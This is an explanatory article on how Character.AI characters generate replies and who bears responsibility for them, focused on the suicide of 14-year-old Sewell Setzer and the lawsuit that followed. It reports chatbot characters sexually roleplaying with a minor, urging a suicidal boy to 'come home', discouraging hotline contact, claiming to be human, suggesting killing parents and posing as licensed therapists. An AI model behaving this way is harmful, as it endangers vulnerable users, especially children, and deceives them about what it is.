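# Who is responsible for what a Character.AI character says: user-written characters, romantic roleplay and the Sewell Setzer case

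## How a Character.AI character is written and how it produces a reply

Character.AI is a chatbot service where users create characters (a pirate, a study partner, a queen from a television series) and the company's own language model writes the characters' replies. When a character harms somebody, the company points to the users who wrote it and steered the chat, while critics point to the model and the company's design of the service. The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the site. His mother sued the company that October.

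Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in November 2021. Its early history is described in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The order recites the allegations of Sewell Setzer's mother and takes them as true without testing them, as the rules require at that early stage. According to the order, the two men had built LaMDA at Google, a language model that learned open-ended conversation from human dialogue and stories. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. A phone app followed in May 2023. In August 2024 the company announced a deal, worth $2.7 billion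 according to the complaint, that gave Google a licence to its model and took both founders back to Google.

In between, the service had grown very large. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarising a talk by one of the company's engineers, reports that traffic rose from about 300 messages a second to more than 30,000 in roughly 18 months. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites press and web-traffic figures of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, most of them 24 or younger. The company planned from the start to leave the characters to the public. One founder said the plan was to "launch something general, and let people find the use cases", a remark quoted in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of the site's young users. That study counts more than 10 million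 characters. The company's community guidelines, in the copy that ConductAtlas archives, give hundreds of millions, a figure that may include characters their authors keep private. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which it hoped would set a precedent for teen safety (Fortune, 2025). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### The character card

A person creates a character by filling in a form. That person is the card author, and the completed form is the character card. The card has a name, a short description that appears beside the name in the site's listings, and a greeting, which is the character's opening message. It also has a long description of up to 500 characters of text, in which the card author can have the character describe its own traits, history and mannerisms. The last field, the definition, can hold up to 32,000 characters of any text,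 including background, rules of behaviour and sample dialogue.

The typical character card has only a name, a tagline and an opening scene, judging by about three million character pages that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33% of the characters had a long description, and only 4% had a definition. The site encourages short cards, since its quick creation mode takes less than a minute and requires a greeting but not a long description or a definition. The 4% may be somewhat low, because the researchers used the pages that other users can see and so would have missed definitions that were hidden.

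The card reaches the model as text. Blake and colleagues describe the name, description, definition and greeting as prompts, meaning instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, and the company's published code handles them the same way. A great many characters use the same model, and the text of the card distinguishes the pirate from the study partner. Lee and Joseph mention that users also shape characters through "lightweight fine-tuning", a small adjustment of the model itself.

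### From the card to the prompt

The chatting user, often a stranger to the card author, picks a character from the listings and may write a user persona, a role with its own name and traits. Each time the user sends a message, the company's software assembles one long text, the prompt, for the model to continue. According to Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of the company's engineering post on prompt design, the prompt includes the character, the user persona, the conversation so far and any pinned memories. It also reflects various attributes of the user, the type of chat, whether the person is typing or speaking, and any experiments the company is running at the time. The company was building billions of these prompts a day.

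It also published the tool it used. RepositoryStats' *character-ai / prompt-poet* dates the code to July 2024, and the documentation of *Prompt Poet* defines a prompt by a short formula:

P = f(T, D, L)

P is the finished prompt. T is the template, a layout with blanks, and D is the data that fills them, such as the card and the messages. L is the maximum length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The function f fills in the template and shortens the result to fit L. Users write most of D, while the company writes T and sets L.

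The template can include sentences that no user wrote and that the chatting user never sees. In Groeneveld's examples, the software adds an instruction to keep answers short when the chatting user switches to voice, and it adds sample homework answers when the user asks about homework. A basic template in *Prompt Poet* opens with the statement that the model is a chatbot from Character.AI, "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans".

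Another sample in the package follows the layout of a Character.AI chat more closely. It starts with the date and the character's name, title and description. The definition comes next, line by line, as if a narrator were speaking it, followed by the user persona under the chatting user's name. Then come a message the user has pinned and the conversation itself, where the pinned message appears again in its original place. The last line is just the character's name and a colon, so a model that continues text will add something the character might plausibly say next. The printed sample contains no sentence about being helpful or harmless. Both templates are examples for outside programmers and date from some months after Setzer's death, so they may not match the prompts behind his chats.

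Long chats exceed the length limit, and the software then drops the oldest messages first. In one demonstration in the documentation, a four-message exchange about homework under an 80-token limit loses its first two messages, while the opening instruction stays. Groeneveld explains that the company deliberately cuts more than it needs to, because moving the cutting point less often lets its servers reuse earlier computation. How much a character can use from last week's conversation therefore depends partly on the company's computing costs. Memory features reduce this loss by keeping chosen facts available after the older messages are dropped. Wang (2025), in *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*, reports that in May 2025 the company added one for all users, called "chat memories", where they type key facts for the character to keep.

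### The draw and the filter

Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. Each reply is therefore one draw from the distribution

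p(reply | model, card, user persona, conversation, memory)

Here p is a probability between 0 and 1, and the upright bar means "given". "Reply" is any text the character might produce. "Model" is the trained network that the company runs, including the tendencies it learned in training. "Card" is the text of the character card, "user persona" is the role the user has written for themselves, "conversation" is the earlier messages that still fit under the limit, and "memory" is the facts that a memory feature has kept. The formula leaves out the template, which shapes how the card, persona, conversation and memory are presented to the model. Both the template and the model belong to the company.

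Character.AI has also used more than one model. In December 2024 the company said it had developed a separate model for teenagers over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). From then until the ban on open-ended chat, a 16-year-old and a 30-year-old who opened the same card and typed the same words got replies from different models. Setzer's chats ended before the teen model was introduced. Adults can choose among several models, which the site offers as "chat styles".

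Between the draw and the screen stands the output filter. The company's guidelines describe classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, which remove sensitive content from the model's responses, with stricter ones for users under 18. The teen version of late 2024 also blocked output more aggressively, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. Write F(reply) = 1 for a reply that passes and 0 for one that the filter blocks. If the chatting user tries again after every block, the chance that a given reply is the one to appear is

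p(reply) × F(reply) ÷ (the total probability of all replies that pass)

Suppose the model could give only three replies, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the filter blocks the second. The other two then appear with probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14, in the same proportion as before. The filter cannot add a better reply that the model had no tendency to write. To change what the model tends to produce, the company has to change the model or the prompt.

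The user still has some influence after the model draws a reply. They can regenerate it, which draws another reply from the same distribution. If a kind of reply has a 5% chance on each draw, the chance of getting it at least once in ten draws is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A user who keeps regenerating can therefore steer a story a long way without typing any of it, but only toward replies the model could already produce. Users can also rate replies from one to four stars. Ratings slowly change later replies, mainly those of the same character, so a popular character is partly shaped by many people who have chatted with it.

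Finally, a user can edit the character's reply. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* covers the December 2024 changes, which removed this option for teenagers. An edited line stays in the conversation under the character's name, and later replies build on it. A transcript alone may therefore not show who wrote a given line, and finding out would require the company's records of edits.

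### A gruff innkeeper

An invented card for a character named Bram has two lines of text. The description is "A gruff innkeeper at a crossroads inn", and the greeting is "Wipe your boots. What do you want?" A user with no persona asks whether there is a room for the night. Bram grunts, drops a key on the counter and replies, "One left, top of the stairs. Roof leaks when the wind's in the north. Two coppers, and the stew's extra."

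The card author wrote the inn, the gruffness and the greeting, whose clipped style the reply copies. The user brought up the room. The model added the key, the leak, the north wind, the price and the stew. It has learned from a great deal of fiction that inns of this sort serve stew and charge in coppers, so the card made such details likely without containing them. If the card had named a famous innkeeper from a novel, the model could have supplied far more from the name alone, including a past and a way of talking.

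The shares also shift as the chat goes on. If the chatting user orders the stew, every later draw depends on that order. By the company's figures for mid-2024, the average message on the site followed 180 earlier messages, and because the two sides take turns, the model wrote about half of those. Even at forty characters a message, that history amounts to 7,200 characters, compared with fewer than 80 on Bram's card. A card with a full definition would keep a much larger share, but few of the cards in Lee and Joseph's sample have one.

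The two lines still matter. Replacing "gruff" with "cheerful" would change nearly every reply, perhaps including the price of the room. A short instruction can greatly affect the replies while making up almost none of the text, so the number of words each party wrote doesn't measure their influence.

### Three parties behind the word "user"

In arguments about Character.AI, the word "users" often covers two roles. The card author writes the character, usually without knowing who will talk to it, and need not take part in any of the conversations. The chatting user takes part in every conversation but may never have seen the character's definition. Sometimes one person fills both roles. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of the site's official Discord, a chat forum, and found that 59% created characters of their own. These members were among the site's most engaged users, and half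 were aged 13 to 17. Casual visitors probably create fewer characters. The difference between card author and chatting user matters when the company says that users are responsible for a harmful reply, because it could mean a stranger who wrote the card or the person who was harmed.

The third party is the company, which supplies the model, the template, the length limit, the filter and the listings. It also decides which characters each age group can reach, and its guidelines limited teenagers to a narrower set. The company has also written cards itself. The Florida order distinguishes the "default" characters that Character.AI provided from the "custom" ones that users made. For a default character, the company can still point to what the chatting user typed, but not to an outside card author.

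How much each party contributes to a custom character is disputed. Garcia alleges in her complaint that such characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data, although the card influences them. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida repeated that allegation in its summary of the facts, then said it was uncertain how much the card and the user persona influence a character.

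## Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Much of what the public knows about the case comes from Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, who recovered part of his chat history after he died. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her account in May 2025, when it decided whether her suit could go ahead. The court assumed her allegations were true for that stage only and did not find that they were. No trial tested the account, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Journalists have read some of the chat logs, and their reports support most of her chronology but complicate a few of her claims.

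### April 2023 to February 2024

Setzer downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, when it was still rated for ages 12 and over. He tried a character playing a teacher and another that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but he talked mostly to figures from the *Game of Thrones* franchise, above all Daenerys Targaryen, an exiled princess who raises dragons. Garcia told CBS News that Setzer talked with several characters but had a romantic and sexual relationship with one. By the summer he was focused mainly on that character, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a *New York Times Magazine* article that drew on unpublished chats.

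Garcia alleges that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. He received his first demerit at the end of August, after he spent a long session on the app and napped in class the next day. In October he received seven. Late in the year he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with a card his parents had given him for snacks.

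His parents sent him to a therapist for five sessions, and the therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and recommended that he spend less time on social media. Garcia's complaint dates the sessions to November and December 2023. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who reported on the case the week she sued, puts them in early 2024.

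On 23 February 2024 Setzer, who was 14, talked back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Garcia alleges that he then tried to reach the app through her Kindle and work computer. On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character and died by suicide. The court's order misprints the year as 2025, and some press accounts give the wrong month.

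This sequence fits Garcia's claim that the app caused her son's decline. It could also fit if he was becoming depressed for other reasons and turned to the app more as his depression worsened. Garcia told Roose that her son had never had serious mental health problems before, which somewhat supports her explanation, but the dates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### The card and the fiction behind it

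Character.AI told Roose that a user had created the Daenerys character without permission from HBO, which made the television series, or from other rights holders. Roose's column, which also ran in The Star as *Can AI be blamed for a teen's suicide* (2024), does not name that user. The company has an interest in attributing the character to a user, but its claim is plausible because users write most of the characters on the site.

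Setzer may have written the Daenerys card himself. In a later court filing, which is attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia's lawyers wrote that Setzer "created characters" that produced sexual messages and encouraged suicide. They did not name the characters, and they may have meant cards that he wrote or been describing his roleplay loosely. If the 14-year-old did write the Daenerys card, there was no outside author to blame.

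Whoever wrote the character card did not have to include much detail, because Daenerys is among the best-known characters in recent television and the model would have associated a good deal with her name alone. Barron describes a fictional world with a royal family known for its silver-white hair and its dragons, in which brothers and sisters have children together. The courtly forms of address in the chats fit that world, as does the idea of Setzer as the princess's brother. The talk of home also fits, since Daenerys grows up in exile and spends much of the story trying to return to Westeros, the continent her family once ruled.

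### What Setzer wrote

Setzer used at least three personas, which The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) lists as Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero. Aegon is a traditional Targaryen name, and Jaeden has the surname Targaryen in the court's order. The model followed these roles closely. In one exchange, the character tells Aegon it was worried when it had not seen its "little brother" all morning, and he answers that he was in the training yard.

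On his last day, Setzer called the character his baby sister, and it called him its sweet brother. In other chats, he had been the younger sibling. A fixed line in the character's card would probably have kept their relative ages the same, so the sibling relationship more likely came from his messages and personas, with the model adapting to each version.

He also wrote about his own life, telling the character that his world was cruel and that he meant nothing in it. Garcia alleges that he mentioned his age in chats and that the sexual replies continued anyway. Barron, who read many of the logs, confirms that sexual roleplay was frequent and that both sides took part.

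The idea of a reunion also seems to have come from Setzer. Barron reports that late in 2023 he began to talk about "coming home" to Daenerys. He apologised for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The character asked him to promise never to leave again, told him to get there as quickly as he could, and then to come home. In the messages Barron quotes from this chat, Setzer brings up the reunion and the character is the first to use the word "home". Barron does not print the whole conversation, so Setzer may have used the word earlier.

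### The request that he stay faithful

The court's order reproduces an exchange in which Setzer promises the character that he will keep living and keep trying to get back to it, and asks it not to hurt itself either. The character agrees and asks him for one more promise. When he says he will do anything, it asks him to stay loyal and faithful to it and to turn away other women's romantic interest.

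The model brought up other women and faithfulness. Setzer's "anything" had left room for this, but none of his quoted messages mentions either subject. Neither the order nor Barron marks any line of the exchange as edited, although the company says some of the character's more sexual replies had been edited, presumably by Setzer.

It is harder to say why the model added this request. The card may have described Daenerys as jealous. Possessive lovers are also common in the romantic fiction that language models learn from, and by then Setzer had spent months telling the character that it was his only love. Any of these would make the request more likely, and all three may have contributed. The exchange also shows how mixed the replies could be. Within a few lines the character accepts a promise to stay alive, as one would want, and then tries to keep a 14-year-old away from other relationships.

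### What the character said about suicide

Setzer talked about suicide to more than one character. In September 2023 he told a therapist character, "Are-you-feeling-okay", that he might kill himself. By Barron's account, the character begged him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or call a suicide hotline. He answered that it didn't understand. So the company's system could produce standard crisis advice, at least for that character and that message.

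When Setzer, writing as Daenero, told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself, it demanded to know why he would do such a thing. In the version Roose quotes, it then said that it would not let him hurt himself or leave, and that it would die if it lost him. He replied that perhaps they could die together. The character's replies discouraged suicide, but they were what a woman in love might say in a story, and they did not refer him to anyone else for help.

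Barron finds in the logs that the character tried to talk Setzer out of it when he used words such as "suicide", but urged him to come when he wrote that he was trying to get to the character or would see it soon. This makes sense for a model that continues text, because an explicit mention of suicide suggests a scene of pleading, while a promise to arrive soon suggests a reunion. Former Google employees told Barron that engineers had the same problem with Meena, an earlier chatbot whose lead engineers were Character.AI's two founders. They could get Meena to respond properly to explicit talk of suicide, but hints and euphemisms were much harder.

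One exchange in the complaint does not fit the pattern. Garcia alleges that the character asked her son whether he had a plan for suicide, that he expressed doubts about the one he was considering, and that it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. He was speaking plainly here, and the reply, as the complaint presents it, encouraged him. Garcia and her lawyers at Tech Justice Law also allege that the character repeatedly returned to the subject. In the conversation Barron describes, which may be the same one, the talk returned to romance within minutes.

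In the chats that Roose and Barron quote, the Daenerys character tells Setzer not to hurt himself. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the character at no stage de-escalated the situation. Garcia made a narrower claim to the Senate, that the chatbot never told her son it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. The published exchanges with Daenerys support that claim.

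### The last exchange

On the evening of 28 February, Setzer told the character he loved it and promised to come home to it. It called him Daenero, said it loved him too, and asked him to come home as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it told him to please do so.

In the fiction, a princess is calling an absent lover back to her, but Setzer almost certainly meant something else. In the days without his phone, he had written in his journal about leaving this reality and "shifting" to Westeros, where Daenerys was waiting for him. In his last entry he wrote 29 times that he would shift. He no longer separated the story from his own death, and the character's reply applied to both.

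The model could use only the part of this history that was still in its prompt. Setzer had talked about suicide with this character over the winter. If the length limit had pushed those messages out by the end of February, the model was continuing a love story, and a warm welcome was by far the most likely next line. If they were still there, the prompt held both his wish to die and his promise to come home, and the model still produced the welcome. The second case would be worse for the company, though even in the first the company had chosen how much of a conversation its model could use.

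Another message could change this reading. The brief attached to Garcia's testimony describes something Setzer wrote to the character minutes before he died and calls it the most significant evidence so far, but the public copy blacks out the words. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had seen his final messages but that she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed them as confidential trade secrets. The argument that the model treated the conversation only as a story would be very hard to defend if he stated his intention plainly, but both readings would remain possible if he used the same coded language as before.

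### What is not public

The full text of the Daenerys card is not public, so readers can't check whether the card's author asked for a jealous or romantic character or wrote little more than a name and a greeting. Judging by Lee and Joseph's sample, most cards on the site are that brief. If this one was too, the model and the television series supplied most of the personality.

The complete logs are also missing, and Garcia recovered only some of the exchanges. Her lawyers attached one transcript to the complaint and filed spreadsheets of evidence with the court, while outsiders have the screenshots she chose and the passages that reporters quoted. These excerpts can prove that the character wrote a certain line, but not how often it wrote such lines or what share of its replies were harmless. They also don't show which replies Setzer regenerated until he got one he preferred. Garcia says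 that she cannot tell what the model first wrote when a reply is labeled "edited", and that the company should be able to.

Character.AI has not said which version of its model wrote the replies. There may have been several, since Setzer used the service for more than ten months. Without knowing the version, nobody outside the company can give the same model the same character card and messages and see how often it replies "please do".

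Little is known about the filter either. The Independent describes a sexual chat that continued after the app displayed a notice that the AI sometimes generates replies that break the company's guidelines, so some kind of filter was running. Roose reports that the pop-ups directing users to a suicide hotline were not yet active when Setzer died. The company has not disclosed what the filter looked for or how strict it was for a 14-year-old user. The character's last reply may have passed because a classifier checked it for suicide-related content and found nothing wrong, or because no classifier was checking for such content.

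## The case that users write the harmful characters

Character.AI makes four claims in its defence that people often treat as one: users write the character cards; the people chatting steer the story; those people can also rewrite the character's replies, as the company says Setzer did; and the site tells everyone that the characters are fiction. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, because they depend on different evidence and don't all blame the same person.

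### The company's position

Character.AI makes the broadest claim in its terms of service. In the May 2026 version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer and User Risk Assumption*, users acknowledge that the company does not screen content in advance and that AI chats are unpredictable. They also agree to bear all the risks of using what the characters tell them. The company caps its liability at $100 and disclaims liability for third-party material, "including Characters created by third parties and any Generated Content". Generated content is the text the model produces, so this clause classifies the model's own replies as third-party material.

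Character.AI's terms make users the owners of the characters they create and the content they generate, according to Terms.Law, a legal commentary site. Under the same paragraph, the company gets a licence to use all of it for any purpose, including promoting the service, and keeps that licence if the user deletes the account. A contract that makes a user the owner of a reply can't settle who wrote it. This version of the terms also dates from two years after Setzer's death, so he may have accepted different wording.

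In court the company relied on other arguments. In its January 2025 motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, summarised in Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), it argued that the First Amendment protects expressive content from such claims, that users have a right to receive that content, and that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas. None of these arguments depends on who wrote the Daenerys character. Calvert points out that a court can avoid asking who is speaking by relying on users' right to receive speech.

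The company has talked about users as creators mostly to reporters. In March 2025, after characters imitating Setzer had appeared on the site, it told Fortune (2025) that users create hundreds of thousands of new characters every day. It had removed the Setzer characters and was adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters. It also said that its staff moderated characters both proactively and in response to reports. A blocklist is a form of advance screening, which the company says in its later terms that it does not do. Perhaps it means only that nobody reads each character card before it goes live. That would be understandable, since at one minute per card, reviewing 200,000 new cards a day would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

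### What users put on the cards

Card authors choose what kind of character to make, and the best evidence of their choices comes from Lee and Joseph's study of the site. They started with the users whose characters appeared on the homepage, then followed the links to the accounts those users followed, and repeated this until they had visited more than two-thirds of the accounts they knew of. They took up to five random characters from each account, which gave them 3,023,955 characters. Their main analysis used about 2.1 million greetings that were mainly in English and longer than 50 letters.

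At least 25.5% of these characters belonged to a fandom, meaning the following of a particular fictional world or celebrity. For this figure, Lee and Joseph counted only characters whose names or greetings clearly pointed to one. A looser count gave 53.8%. To find themes that cut across fandoms, they masked the names and used software to group the greetings by the remaining text. Romance was prominent. The most popular romantic theme was the shy school crush, but there were also arranged marriages to princes and mafia bosses, and boyfriends and husbands who ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. Other groups contained therapists, or characters who comfort a user in distress. Human annotators agreed with the software's choice of theme 69% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the results are more reliable for ranking themes than for estimating how common each one is.

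The greetings also tended to give the chatting user less power than the other characters. Two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the exercise each judged 300 greetings. They rated the user as less powerful in 43% of their answers and more powerful in 17%.

This supports the company up to a point. If a greeting introduces a cold and possessive husband and the model plays him that way, it has done what the card author asked, and the author is responsible for asking. Lee and Joseph judge that most of the site is fairly benign fan fiction. But they saw how people created characters, not how people used them, and they say they cannot draw direct conclusions about the dangers for minors from their findings. A chat with the cruel husband may end in five minutes or turn into a story about his reform, and a chat that opens with a friendly greeting could lead to something much worse.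 The sample also leaves out private characters and probably overrepresents popular ones.

### Cards written around suicide and abuse

Reporters who searched for harmful characters found worse ones. Soon after Garcia sued, Futurism found dozens of characters built around suicide. One had a profile that promised support for people with depression and listed suicide prevention among its skills. It had logged 1.5 million chats and opened by placing the user in a suicidal scene. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls another character that took offence when the reporters said they wanted human help, and that discouraged them from contacting a hotline. Fortune reports that the BBC found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell.

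Some of these users are organised. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, traced harmful characters on several platforms to particular communities, including true-crime fans, groups that had formed around getting past safeguards, and existing networks of accounts that promote eating disorders and self-harm. The people who wrote these characters knew what they were making, and any account of responsibility should include them.

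Even so, the two suicide-themed characters differ in how much the card author wrote. The author probably wrote the opening scene, because the greeting is a field on the card. The discouraging remark about the hotline answered something the reporters had just typed. The author could have made such a remark more likely, for example by describing the character as jealous of outside help, but could not have written it as a reply to the reporters.

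The model can write far more text from a character card than the card contains. Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese comic, had the second most chats of any character in Lee and Joseph's sample, with 333 million. His greeting is "Bow down before me, you fool," though there may be a longer definition behind it. If the model had written only one reply in each chat, it would still have written hundreds of millions of lines. Whoever wrote the greeting did not decide what Sukuna would tell any particular person, and usually had no way of finding out.

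404 Media reported users' complaints that many characters, written by different people, had become worse at roleplay within days or weeks of each other. Character.AI denied making major changes. Users may have imagined some of the decline, but if many characters did change together, the people who wrote them probably didn't cause it.

The company also decides what to do with a card once a user has written it. In a joint complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other consumer groups accused the company of promoting therapist characters as well as hosting them. Garcia alleged that supposed mental health professionals were among the characters the site recommended most often. One such character, called "Psychologist", had 197 million chats in Lee and Joseph's data.

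These numbers weaken the argument that the platform is too large to review. The company could hardly read every new card, but about 48,000 characters, or 1.6% of the sample, accounted for more than 80% of all chats. Two people spending five minutes on each card could read those in a year. A suicide-themed character with 1.5 million chats is therefore much harder to excuse than a new one.

A fan-made Daenerys card might well have passed such a review. None of the reporters' finds concerns her, and characters borrowed from popular fiction are common. Lee and Joseph note that a company cannot easily control where a conversation goes after the greeting. That is a fair defence of the company's moderation, but it does little to support the claim that users wrote the harm. The company can find and remove an openly harmful card, but when a card looks harmless and the chat turns harmful anyway, most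 of what went wrong happened after the card's author had finished. A card with a hidden definition may look harmless to outside readers, but the company can read the definition.

### Who steers the story

A user can steer a conversation with a harmless character almost anywhere, and some people work hard to get forbidden material. One user told the Carolina News & Reporter that she had spent a long time trying to get around the filter for more sexual replies. When an adult succeeds at this, it is hard to say that the character imposed anything on her.

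Outsiders can also mistake play for harm. Blake and colleagues think this happens in chatbot research, where researchers may class a teenager who is trolling a character as distressed. They cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which automatic classifiers often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* roleplay as harmful. A threatening message means something different in a horror story that the user started, and a transcript cut to its worst few lines may not show who started the story.

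But a user who chooses the subject has not asked for everything the character says about it. In December 2024 the parents of two young Texans sued the company. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), they allege that a 17-year-old complained to a character about his parents limiting his screen time, and that it answered that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents. According to the suit, then, the character was the one that brought up killing. The request that Setzer stay faithful is similar.

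Some of what users type is about their own lives rather than the story, as when Setzer wrote about his unhappiness. The argument that users steer the conversation is strongest for adults who know what they want from a scene and weakest for a child in distress, whose messages turn it dark because of how he feels. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes a March 2025 filing in which Garcia's lawyers built on this point, arguing that the company had designed a chatbot that it knew, or should have known, would do these things. If they are right, it is a weak defense that a particular boy's messages prompted the chatbot's responses.

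### The replies that Setzer is said to have edited

Character.AI made its most specific claim about Setzer when the suit became public in October 2024. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that "in a number of instances" the user rewrote the character's responses to make them explicit (*Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*). He said the most sexually graphic responses came from the user, not the character.

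Ruoti did not say how many replies Setzer had edited, and he was talking only about the most graphic sexual content. He did not say that Setzer had rewritten the character's remarks about suicide, its request for faithfulness or its last message. He also didn't say what the replies had contained before the edits. They could have been innocent, or already sexual but less graphic.

Garcia has answered indirectly. With her Senate testimony in September 2025, she submitted explicit messages that she says her son received from chatbots, and called them sexual abuse (Garcia, 2025). She cannot check the original wording of edited replies. Her lawyers, who also represent the families in the Texas case, told Michigan Public that none of the chat logs they cited in that case had been edited. That means editing can't be a general explanation for such material, though it does not settle what happened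 in Setzer's chats.

If Ruoti is right, Setzer influenced more than the lines he rewrote, because later replies build on edited ones. But the company created the edit button and still offered it to minors at the time. OODA Loop reports that the button let users add content the company might otherwise have blocked. So even on the company's account, a 14-year-old could add explicit text to a character's replies.

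### Whether everyone knew it was fiction

By the time of the suit, every chat carried a notice that what the characters say is made up. The company told CBS News it would revise the notice to remind users that the AI is not a real person. The new version, in place by December 2024, told users to "treat everything it says as fiction" and not to rely on the AI for facts or advice, but Setzer could only have seen an earlier version.

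Most users surely understand these notices, which make it harder to claim that the company hid what the characters were. The complaint that characters insist they are human also has an answer. A fictional person who claims to be a person is only staying in role, just as a ship's captain in a story ought to say that he is a ship's captain.

But a user may want to step out of the story for a moment. Laurie Segall, who runs a media company and tested the site, told CBS News that her team asked a character whether it was human. It replied that it was a human sitting behind a screen. A user who sincerely asks that question gets an answer in character, near a standing notice that contradicts it. The company's marketing had praised this ability, and the Kentucky Attorney General's January 2026 complaint quotes its promise that characters are "good at pretending to be real".

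The notice is least convincing beside a character that offers professional help. People who open a chat with a therapist character often want therapy, and a warning not to rely on the replies defeats the character's apparent purpose. The consumer groups objected to therapist characters that claimed to hold licences and promised confidentiality. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued over a character called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave a false licence number, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

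Setzer seems to have believed he could enter the character's world. A boy with that belief could read every notice, agree that Daenerys's world was made up, and still want to go there.

### Game characters, Dungeons & Dragons and fan fiction

The company's lawyers compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also cited an earlier case about *Dungeons & Dragons*. Both comparisons concerned free speech, but they also have moral force. People have long enjoyed frightening and immoral characters, and few think that a reader who loves a murderous vampire has been tricked into approving of murder. Dark romance sells well to adults who know what they are buying. Lee and Joseph say that the site's troubled boyfriends closely resemble those in existing romance novels, and that scholars disagree about whether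 the genre reinforces traditional gender roles or helps readers challenge them.

Roleplay can do things for people that a printed story cannot. Some greetings in the sample let users rehearse coming out as transgender, or play an autistic person whose partner is kind during a meltdown. Blake and colleagues found that young people used characters to calm down, experiment with stories and try out identities. If the company had to remove everything that might upset a vulnerable user, many others would lose something they value.

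Comparing Daenerys to a game character, however, weakens the company's argument that users wrote her. A studio's writers script most of what a traditional game character says, and the studio can test those lines before anyone plays. If the comparison holds, the company is in the studio's position.

*Dungeons & Dragons* comes closer, because players improvise. One of them, the dungeon master, describes the world and speaks for the characters the other players meet. The rulebook's publisher isn't at the table and can't be held responsible for what the dungeon master says. On Character.AI, the card author resembles someone who wrote a page of notes for an adventure, the chatting user is a player, and the model does the dungeon master's job. The company therefore resembles a publisher that also sends a dungeon master to every table, including tables where the only player is 14. A decent human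 dungeon master who heard a boy talk about dying would stop the game and speak to him out of character.

Character cards also differ from fan fiction. A fan fiction writer chooses every sentence and can put a warning at the top that describes what is coming. A card author supplies a premise, and the model and a stranger write the rest, which nobody has read in advance.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression that people create with any other tool. Taken as a claim about authorship, this would make the user a writer and the model something like a pen, although a pen doesn't add sentences of its own. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, argued nearly the opposite in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. He said a chatbot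 gets some rough parameters and then "it's on its own". That is a good reason to doubt that the card author wrote the replies, and also a reason to doubt that anyone at the company did. This is why the families' case depends on the company's decision to build and release such a system, not on anyone there having chosen the words.

The argument based on adult readers doesn't account for younger users. A bookshop can sell dark romance to a woman of 30 without selling it to a boy of 14. When Garcia sued, Ruoti said that the protections took minors into account, but that "the user experience is the same for any age". By the end of the year, the company had introduced a separate model for teenagers, and adults continued to write and read what they liked.

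## The case that the platform produces the behaviour

In December 2024, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate model and expected its characters to behave differently without anyone rewriting their character cards. In a blog post quoted by Axios, the company said its goal was "to guide the model away from certain responses or interactions". It hoped teenagers would see fewer suggestive replies, whether or not they prompted for them. TechRadar described the result as an end to romance between characters and teenagers. The company also cut the number of characters that teenagers could reach, so it evidently thought the cards mattered too. Still, if replacing one model can make characters across the site less romantic, the romance can't have come only from the people who wrote the cards.

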